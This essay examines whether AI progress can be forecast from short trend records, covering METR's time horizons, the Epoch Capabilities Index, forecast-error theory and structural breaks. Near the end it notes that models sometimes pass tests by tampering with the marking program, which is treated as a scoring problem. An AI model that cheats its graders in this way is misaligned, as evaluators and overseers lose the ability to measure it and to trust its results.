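# Can AI progress be forecast from data when the record is short and recent events dominate it?

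## What records of AI progress exist, and why do the latest entries count for so much?

An AI forecast is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do at some later date. Forecasters make one by polling experts, comparing AI with earlier technologies, modelling the chips and research labour that go into new systems, or extending a trend in test results. Only the last method relies purely on data. The forecaster chooses an indicator, which is a number that represents how capable a system is. She plots it for past systems against their release dates and fits a line or curve through the points. Then she extends the curve to the level she is interested in and reads off the date.

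The best-known forecast of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete and found that it had doubled about every 212 days since 2019. They extended this trend and projected that AI systems would complete tasks that take a human one month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

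The calculation starts from the best system they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stood at 59 minutes in February 2025. Reaching one month, or 167 hours, requires an increase of about 170 times, or 7.4 doublings. At 212 days each, these take a little over four years, so the line crosses one month in the middle of 2029. The calculation uses no theory of why AI improves, so the answer depends only on the choice of data points and the shape of the curve fitted to them. Using only models from 2024, the same team got a doubling time of 104 days, which moves the crossing to spring 2027.

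### METR's time horizon

The length in that forecast is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To measure it, METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate where METR lacks usable timings. In the original set of 170 tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script took people three seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies took eight hours. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times, a program marks the results, and METR fits this curve:

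success probability = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

*t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The S-shaped function σ(*x*) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an *h* of 59 minutes. On a task that takes a person 59 minutes, the two logarithms cancel, and the model should succeed half the time because σ(0) is 50%. Kwa and colleagues also put its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes, and the two figures together imply a β of about 1 (with natural logarithms). The odds of success are then about *h* divided by *t*. For a four-hour task, the odds are 59 to 240, or roughly one to four, which is a success rate of about 20%.

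The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish much faster than people do, as METR explains on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% is an average success rate across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first set of estimates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

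The tasks are also self-contained, clearly specified and automatically markable. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that the time horizon greatly overstates the length of real research work that AI can do. METR has begun to test work that can't be marked automatically. In its November 2026 update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecast based on the time horizon is therefore primarily a forecast about well-specified technical tasks, and extending it to other work requires further argument.

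Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates. This counts in the method's favour, because METR did not build in the exponential growth that appears when the horizons are plotted against time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other widely used indicator is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It combines many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, into a single score per model. The index addresses the problem that a trend based on one benchmark ends early. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, which means the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer distinguish them.

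It does so with an item response model, a statistical tool from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. Suppose that one pupil sat only the easy paper in a school, another sat only the hard paper, and a third sat both. The third pupil's two marks show how much harder the hard paper was, and with that a teacher can compare the other two, who never answered the same question. The ECI treats AI models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation, which closely resembles METR's:

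score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. A computer adjusts all the *C*s, *D*s and αs at once until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairings, but the models can still be compared because the sets of benchmarks they were tested on overlap.

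Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have no natural unit. Epoch AI set the published scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150, as it explains in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Ten points do not correspond to any number of minutes or dollars. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where what counts as an equal step depends on the modelling assumptions. METR's measure, which is in minutes, is easier to interpret, but the ECI can draw on many more tests.

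Forecasters extend the ECI in the same way. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, on which GPT-5 scored 2.65, and extended that trend to about 4.4 units in October 2028. To interpret that score, they had to convert it into a time horizon, and got 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### Fifteen models

Both trends are based on frontier models, which are models at or near the best measured capability when released. There are few of these. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the 15 that METR's series contained at the end of 2025.

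| Released | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (davinci-002) | OpenAI |
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 (1106) | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | Anthropic |
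| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI |

Seven of the fifteen models cover the five years and four months from February 2019 to June 2024, and the other eight cover the fourteen months from September 2024. The average gap between consecutive models falls from almost eleven months in the first group to two in the second. METR's tracker gained seven more models between February and May 2026, which makes recent models an even larger share of the record. METR warns against treating the tracker as a complete record of the most capable systems.

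People who say that recent events dominate this record can mean three things, and each has its own consequence for a forecast.

Most of the data points are recent, but they affect the long-run trend less than their number suggests. In an ordinary straight-line fit, a point has more influence on the slope the further it lies from the average date, which here is the end of 2023. GPT-2 and GPT-3 alone account for about two-thirds of the total squared distance from that date, so the seven-month doubling time depends heavily on two old models. METR did not re-measure either model when it revised its task suite in January 2026; it combined their old estimates with the new ones. A forecaster who wants the current pace must drop the early points and rely entirely on a dozen or fewer models from a year or two.

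Most of the absolute gain is recent as well. On METR's original task suite, GPT-4o had a horizon of about nine minutes in May 2024, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes eighteen months later. About 95% of those 173 minutes were gained after GPT-4o. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, though with an interval from 5 to 61 hours.

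Under steady exponential growth, each doubling adds as much as everything before it, so the latest stretch always accounts for most of the total. The large recent jump in minutes is therefore not proof of a sudden take-off. Counted in doublings, most of the growth came earlier, with roughly eight doublings from GPT-2, at about two seconds, to GPT-4o and about four from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The size of the jump in minutes doesn't show whether those last four came faster than a steady trend would allow.

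The methods behind the gains are also recent, and this is the most awkward of the three for a forecast. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Ge and colleagues argue that gains from size and data were levelling off by then and that reasoning has driven the trend since. This is one reason they fit a flattening curve to METR's data.

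Another change came when AI systems began to take over parts of AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and attributed most of a recent speed-up there to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But if METR's finding is right, the newest points come from a different process than the points of 2019 to 2023, and a single line through all of them averages over two or three different processes.

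### Why fifteen models are fewer than fifteen observations

Textbook formulas for the uncertainty of a trend usually assume that each point's deviation from the line is independent of the others. Frontier models don't fit that assumption well. OpenAI made eleven of the fifteen models. Several entries are revisions of earlier ones, such as the second versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rival developers also train on much of the same public text and code, and they copy one another's methods within months.

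The measurements also overlap because every model is tested on largely the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between different models' results across tasks, and 0.40 after adjusting for task length. If METR happens to pick tasks that are easy for AI, its estimate of every model's horizon will be too long. Such an error shifts the whole trend line but leaves its slope mostly unchanged, which is why Kwa and colleagues trusted the doubling time more than any single horizon. It also explains how *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) could find steady doubling times even though the horizons themselves were uncertain.

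Shared methods are a worse problem because they change the slope of the trend. When one new training method improves eight models within fourteen months, the forecaster has one observation of the process that produces new methods, rather than eight. She needs to understand that process to forecast several years ahead. If every pair among *n* observations has correlation ρ, their average carries as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent observations. With eight observations and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, that is fewer than two.

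The ECI covers 179 models, but its frontier consists of much the same systems, from the same few companies, as the time horizon's. When the two measures agree, that is some evidence that neither trend is a fluke of one test suite, but they are not independent records of AI progress.

A dispute from November 2026 shows how much a few entries can affect a forecast. METR's work at Anthropic included three unreleased models that the company had finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading and show that the trend itself has steepened. The two readings lead to very different dates, and the choice between them depends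 on a few models, all from one company, that the public cannot test.

The record will lengthen only with time. Meanwhile, forecasters need to work out which features of AI progress they can predict from it, how far ahead, and how much they must rely on knowledge from outside the data.

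## How far ahead can a short series be projected?

The cost records for solar panels, transistors and industrial chemicals are also short, often only 15 or 20 yearly figures each. Forecasters can project the trend from the earlier figures in each record and measure the error against the later ones. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how this error should grow as forecasts reach further ahead, then tested the result against the costs of 53 technologies.

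### Where the error comes from

Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. In each period the logarithm *y* changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock *n*:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Because *y* is a logarithm, a constant drift means exponential change. The same equation works for performance, with an upward drift. *K* is the standard deviation of the shocks, roughly the size of a typical shock.

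Shocks in the random walk model are permanent, so a lucky year raises the values for all later years. An ordinary straight-line fit instead assumes that each point's deviation from the line is independent of the others. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range. They also cite earlier studies in which error bars based on the scatter of past points around a fitted model were too narrow.

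The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* changes. She then multiplies that average by τ, the number of periods ahead, and adds the result to the latest value. The intermediate values cancel out of the average, so the drift estimate depends only on the first and last points in the window. The other points help only to estimate *K*.

Her forecast can go wrong because of shocks that have not happened yet. Each of the τ future periods brings one, with variance *K*², and together they contribute τ*K*² to the expected squared error. It can also go wrong because she has misjudged the drift. An average of *m* independent changes has variance *K*²/*m*, and the same mistake enters the forecast in every one of the τ periods. The mistake therefore grows τ-fold and its square grows τ²-fold, which contributes τ²*K*²/*m*. The sum is

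expected squared error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The square root of this gives the typical error, shown here in multiples of *K*.

| Changes used to estimate the drift | 2 periods ahead | 5 periods | 10 periods | 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

A longer record hardly improves a forecast two periods ahead, because most of the error comes from future shocks. The error from misjudging the drift equals the error from shocks when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the record, *m*, and exceeds it at longer horizons.

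At the end of 2025, METR's series of time horizons covered almost seven years. If the drift was constant throughout, error in estimating it would become the larger source of forecast error only for forecasts more than seven years ahead. For a forecaster who trusts only the fourteen months of data from the reasoning-model period, that threshold falls to fourteen months.

The formula also takes *K* as known. A forecaster who has to estimate *K* from the same few points should multiply the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). That doubles it for five changes and adds about a tenth for 24.

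### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, or backtests. For each technology, they started at a past year, estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast every later year on record. They then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. They chose a short window to get as many tests as possible, and did not claim that it forecasts best.

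The errors grew with distance about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, the tendency of good years to follow good years. They let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and a θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors. With that value, the variance that accumulates over a long stretch is about 1.9 times what independent shocks of the same size would produce, so the typical error is about 1.4 times as large. When they estimated θ from the technologies' own records, however, the average was only about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. The value of 0.63 may partly compensate for other faults in the model.

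Farmer and Lafond's sample makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through the record couldn't have known which technologies to drop. The test also covers only unit costs, so applying its results to AI test scores is a further assumption.

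Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks: *K* was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement (both in natural logarithms). By this formula, a technology that doubles every year has a *K* of about 0.8 doublings. With five years of data, the forecast for five years ahead is five doublings, with a standard deviation of about two and a half. That is a 32-fold improvement, with a one-standard-deviation range from about 6-fold to 180-fold, before any correction for autocorrelation.

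Forecast errors fell steadily as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window of past data to 16 yearly changes, the longest that a reasonable number of their series allowed. The data contain breaks in trend, which Farmer and Lafond did not model, but the breaks were too small or too rare for older data to make the forecasts worse on average.

The follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), replaced time with cumulative production as the explanatory variable and found only slightly smaller errors. When one method overshot, the other usually did too.

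### When the drift has changed

*Forecasting with Breaks* (Clements and Hendry, 2006) defines a structural break as a permanent change in a model's parameters and distinguishes breaks within the record from breaks after the forecast. A forecaster can respond to a break within the record by choosing which data to use, although the choice is harder than it looks.

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that keeping some data from before a break often makes a forecast more accurate. The older data bias the estimate towards a drift that no longer holds, but they also average out more of the noise, which lowers the variance. The expected squared error includes both bias and variance, so a biased forecast can be more accurate than an unbiased one.

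Suppose a forecaster wants to forecast eight quarters ahead from 24 quarterly changes, and the drift shifted by δ per quarter just before the last six.

If she uses all 24 changes, the formula gives an expected squared error of *K*²(8 + 64/24), or 10.67*K*². But 18 of the 24 changes come from before the break, so her estimate of the drift is off by three-quarters of δ. Over eight quarters this builds up to 6δ, which adds 36δ² to the expected squared error. If she uses only the last six changes, her estimate has no bias, and the expected squared error is *K*²(8 + 64/6), or 18.67*K*².

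The short window therefore gives the better forecast only if 36δ² is greater than 8*K*², that is, if δ is above about 0.47*K*. If a typical quarterly shock is 0.4 of a doubling, the threshold is about 0.19 doublings a quarter, roughly the difference between doubling every twelve months and doubling every seven. If progress sped up by less than that, she would still forecast better by ignoring the speed-up, even though it was real.

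But she doesn't know δ and has to estimate it by subtracting the average of the 18 earlier changes from the average of the six later ones. The standard error of that difference is *K*√(1/6 + 1/18), which is also 0.47*K*. In this model the distance of the forecast cancels out, and the threshold always equals one standard error of the estimated change. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, derive the same result for a much wider class of models.

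So her data can barely show the breaks she most needs to judge correctly. If the true change equals the threshold, she has a 16% chance of estimating a slowdown when progress sped up. A conventional test at the 5% level would detect the change only about one time in six. Even if her estimate is exactly right, its 95% interval runs from −0.45*K* to 1.4*K*, which includes both no change and a change three times the threshold.

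Boot and Pick propose a stricter test, for whether a break is large enough to be worth modelling rather than whether it exists. In the example, an estimated change would have to reach about 1.25*K* to pass, against 0.92*K* for the conventional test. Both figures assume that the forecaster knows when the break happened. If she also has to estimate the date from the data, the required change is larger still. According to a short companion piece, *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), a break of unknown date must reach between one and three standard deviations to be worth modelling, depending on where in the record it falls.

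In a standard collection of about 130 American economic series, the same test found breaks that mattered for forecasting only a third to half as often as the usual test suggested. Forecasts that allowed only for those breaks had smaller errors on average. Someone forecasting AI progress may be able to date a break from outside knowledge, such as the release of the first reasoning model, and so avoid part of the penalty. She doesn't avoid it if she looked for an event after noticing a bend in the curve.

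### Using some of the old data

The forecaster can use more than six changes but fewer than 24, and Pesaran and Timmermann derive the best share of older data to include. When δ is below about a third of *K*, she should use the whole record. At the threshold of 0.47*K*, she should add about four of the older quarters, which lowers the expected squared error from 18.67*K*² to about 16.7*K*². When δ is as large as *K*, she should add at most one older quarter. Older data are more useful when the break is small and when few observations follow it. They are also more useful when the series became noisier at the break, because the older points are then more precise.

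This calculation again requires δ. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, calculating the best share from estimated breaks usually did slightly worse than the cruder method of estimating the break date and dropping all earlier data. The estimates were too noisy, even though the shortest series had 100 observations. When a large break came at observation 75 of 100, the standard method for dating breaks placed it at 62 on average.

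The forecaster can get around this problem by averaging a forecast from the long window with one from the short window. In the example, the average has half the bias of the long-window forecast, and its expected squared error is 12.67*K*² + 9δ².

| True change in drift (δ) | All 24 changes | Last 6 changes | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 18.7 | 12.7 |
| 0.47*K* | 18.7 | 18.7 | 14.7 |
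| *K* | 46.7 | 18.7 | 21.7 |
| 2*K* | 154.7 | 18.7 | 48.7 |

(Expected squared errors, in multiples of *K*².)

The average beats both windows for any δ between about 0.27*K* and 0.82*K*, the range in which she can't tell which window is better. It adds little error if nothing changed. It does badly after a very large break, but such a break is easy to see, so she could drop the old data with some confidence.

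Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations show the same pattern with many windows instead of two. When the break was small, a plain average over windows of all lengths did best or close to best among the methods a real forecaster could use. When the break was large, it was better to estimate its date and discard the earlier data. When there was no break, averaging increased the squared error by two or three percent.

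### Shrinkage and simple averages

Equal weights are best only at the threshold. In general, the best weight on the short-window forecast is δ²/(δ² + 0.22*K*²), where 0.22*K*² is the squared standard error of the estimated change. This weight is small for small breaks and approaches one as breaks get larger.

Since δ is unknown, the forecaster can replace δ² in that expression with a prior, a judgement she makes before looking at the series about how large such changes tend to be. If she thinks changes in drift are typically about 0.25*K*, the weight is 22%, so she turns an apparent speed-up of *K* per quarter into a forecast speed-up of 0.22*K*. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards a value that seemed plausible beforehand.

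The forecast now depends on where the prior comes from, and six data points are too few to supply it. Farmer and Lafond had a similar problem with θ. Their series were too short to estimate it reliably for each technology, so they used one value for all 53. They knew this value was probably wrong for most of the technologies, but judged that the noise in separate estimates would do more harm.

Estimated weights also cause trouble outside the study of breaks. Researchers who combine forecasts from different models have repeatedly found that a simple average does at least as well as weights tuned to past accuracy. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the finding to work by Winkler and Makridakis in 1983. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), most explanations point to estimation error: the best weights would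 beat a simple average if the forecaster knew them, but she has to estimate them from limited data, and a simple average requires no estimation. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before their forecasts differ meaningfully.

Simple methods generally benefit from having little to estimate. Exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives older ones steadily less weight, has done well in the Makridakis competitions, where methods are scored on large collections of real series. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, suggest a reason that is relevant to short records: the method adapts fairly quickly after a shift, although its designers meant it to correct for errors in recent measurements.

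The best way to weight past data depends on how the drift changes. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, showed that if the drift changes often and by small amounts, the best weights fade roughly exponentially with age. If it changes rarely and by a lot, they form a step, with one weight for everything before the break and another for everything after it. A forecaster who uses fading weights therefore assumes that change is gradual. Fading weights also reduce the effective amount of data. If each quarter counts for 80% as much as the one after it, 24 quarterly changes carry about as much information as nine equally weighted ones.

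Some methods use the data to choose the window. The procedure in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares a long window with a short one and rejects the long window if their results disagree by more than a set threshold. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) reports that its selection rule was nearly as accurate as using the full sample in simulations without a break, and clearly more accurate in simulations with one. These methods suit long series. The first paper's illustration has 250 observations on each side of the break. With six observations, results from the long and short windows will often disagree by chance.

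Tests on real series don't point to a single best approach either. For monthly inflation, *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) found that windows of 10 to 20 years did better than shorter or longer ones. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared methods on 60 economic series and found that none was consistently best. Modeling the breaks formally sometimes helped, but in many other cases a simple rolling window was enough.

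### The break that hasn't happened yet

All the calculations so far assume that the drift stays constant from now on. Pesaran and Timmermann state that their results hold if no break occurs in the forecast period. A forecaster who discards the data from before the most recent break is in effect assuming that there won't be another for some time. Averaging over windows protects her only against mistakes about past breaks.

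A future change in drift adds more error the further ahead the forecast goes, because it shifts the series again in every later period. Suppose that each quarter there is a one-in-24 chance that the drift changes by *K*, upwards or downwards with equal probability. Over eight quarters, this adds 8.5*K*² to the expected squared error, a little less than the 10.67*K*² that the formula gives for 24 quarters of data. Over sixteen quarters, it adds about 62*K*², compared with 26.7*K*² from the formula. The extra term grows with roughly the cube of the distance, so in a field with frequent breaks it soon becomes much larger than the rest of the error, however long the record.

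Farmer and Lafond note that a drifting μ could make squared errors grow faster than τ², but they found no sign of such growth in forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Frequent large changes in drift were evidently not typical of their 53 technologies. We can't tell from their data whether AI resembles those technologies in this respect.

Castle and colleagues list what a forecaster would need to predict the next break in a series. The break must be predictable in principle, and information that predicts it must exist and be available when she makes the forecast. Her model must already include that information, she needs a workable way to select the right model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. A trend in past test results contains no such information, so she would need other sources to predict a break.

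A forecaster can use methods that recover quickly after a shift. Castle and colleagues studied methods that adjust to their own latest errors. They compare these to insurance, because the forecaster accepts more variance in normal times to avoid a long run of errors in the same direction. They tested such methods on British economic growth from 2008 to 2011. A standard model of growth, inflation and interest rates had a typical error of 2.0 percentage points, because it kept predicting a return to the old growth rate. The same model, altered to start from the latest values and drop the old average, had an error of 1.1 points. For British unemployment from 2009 to 2014, where no comparable shift occurred, the alteration increased the error from 0.9 to 1.1 points.

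These forecasts were for one period ahead and were updated each time. The protection comes only after the break, when the next figures arrive, so it helps someone who can revise her plans every quarter much more than someone who must commit for five years. Recent data can also lead forecasters to underestimate how uncertain their forecasts are. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) describes how this happened in the financial crisis, when forecasters relied on short windows of data from calm years.

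Methods that respond quickly to new data also respond quickly to errors in it. Castle and colleagues point out that a break visible in only one observation looks exactly like a measurement error, although a forecaster should follow the new point after a break and discount it after a measurement error. The random-walk forecast uses the latest value twice, as its starting point and to estimate the drift, so a forecast τ quarters ahead with drift estimated from *m* changes multiplies an error in that value by 1 + τ/*m*. At eight quarters ahead, the error is multiplied by 1.3 if the forecaster uses 24 changes and by 2.3 if she uses only the last six.

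## How reliable are the newest measurements?

The latest model in METR's series affects a forecast more than any other, because forecasters extend the trend line from it. Its horizon is also usually the least certain. In early 2026 the latest model was Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours, slightly wider than the one in METR's data file. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, or 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the estimate is noisy.

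Earlier models had narrower intervals. Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author on the original paper, writes in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that these extended about a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, which METR first put at 4 hours 49 minutes, he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

In a forecast eight quarters ahead, an error in the latest value grows by a factor of 1.3 with a long estimation window and 2.3 with a short one. So if METR's latest horizon is double the true value, the forecast will be 1.3 to 2.3 doublings too high. A forecaster who assumes four months per doubling would then expect a given capability five to nine months too early.

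### Too few long tasks

METR can locate a model's horizon only if its suite includes tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). None takes longer than 30 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore faces very few harder tasks, unlike one with a ten-minute horizon, and the data barely constrain the upper part of its curve.

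Alexander Barry of METR wrote *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) after METR found a mistake in its own calculations. METR chooses each model's horizon *h* and slope β to make the observed results as likely as possible. Its code also penalised steep slopes. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a fit from following noise, but here it made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of earlier models changed less, so the mistake had made progress look a little faster than it was. A fall of 20% is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the recent pace.

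The S-shaped curve causes a similar problem even without any penalty. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks on which the curve predicts almost certain success. In METR's fitting method, one failure where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success counts as heavily as ten failures at even odds. The method fits these unexpected failures better by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Barry demonstrated this by altering the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

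He then tried eleven other ways to fit the curve. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. A version of METR's curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, apparently because there are too few data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

### Noisy human times

METR also needs to know how long each task takes a person. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timing and relies on an expert's estimate, and Kwa says that most of the longer tasks are in this group. Barry calculated that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the task's true length, and 80% of single timed attempts within about a factor of three. By his noise figures, averaging three timed attempts narrows the range for timed tasks to a factor of about 1.8.

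These errors don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest recorded times. Suppose METR has recorded a task as taking 24 hours. The suite contains many more short tasks than long ones, so 24 hours is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. A model that completes the task still gets credit for 24 hours of work.

To estimate the size of this bias, Barry added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction hardly changed the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. He has little confidence in the exact number and can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

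A correction in the other direction would count failed human attempts, which METR ignores when it calculates task lengths. Someone who gives up after six hours has, at least sometimes, shown that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa says METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

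### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them by accident or on purpose. Barry recalculated the horizons using only private tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, in either direction, but the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of long AI research tasks in which the model has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program. Five of them are in the suite. Barry lists four on which Claude Opus 4.5 had room to improve:

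| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Run a model on coding problems, using Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small-scale scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does well on other optimisation tasks. Barry therefore thinks the scores are real and the gap shows how much a few tasks can matter.

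Five tasks can matter this much because there are so few others near the top of the range. METR's weighting increases the effect because it divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a task alone in its family counts three times as much as a task in a family of nine. Repeated attempts at a task also add less information than independent attempts would. METR usually lets a model try each task eight times, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, against about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A model that can do a task tends to do it every time, so eight successes on one long task are closer to one observation than to eight.

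Several defensible calculations from the same test results therefore give quite different horizons for Opus 4.6. (The value for a common slope follows from Barry's noise-corrected figure.)

| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard method, corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard method, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
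| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these estimates lie within METR's interval, so none contradicts what METR published, but they suggest a smaller jump in early 2026. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. That doubling looks like a sudden acceleration. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 would have beaten GPT-5.2 by between a tenth and a third, which looks like an ordinary gain for a new release.

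A model can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that marks it, so testers must decide how to score cheating. METR gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on that decision. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, completes four without cheating, cheats in three and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if the tester accepts the cheating, 40% if she counts it as failure, and 57% if she drops those attempts. With a slope as shallow as that of Opus 4.6 (β of about 0.6), these rates imply horizons of roughly 66, 8 and 26 hours. More test runs wouldn't narrow this range, because it comes from different definitions of success.

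### When longer tasks aren't harder

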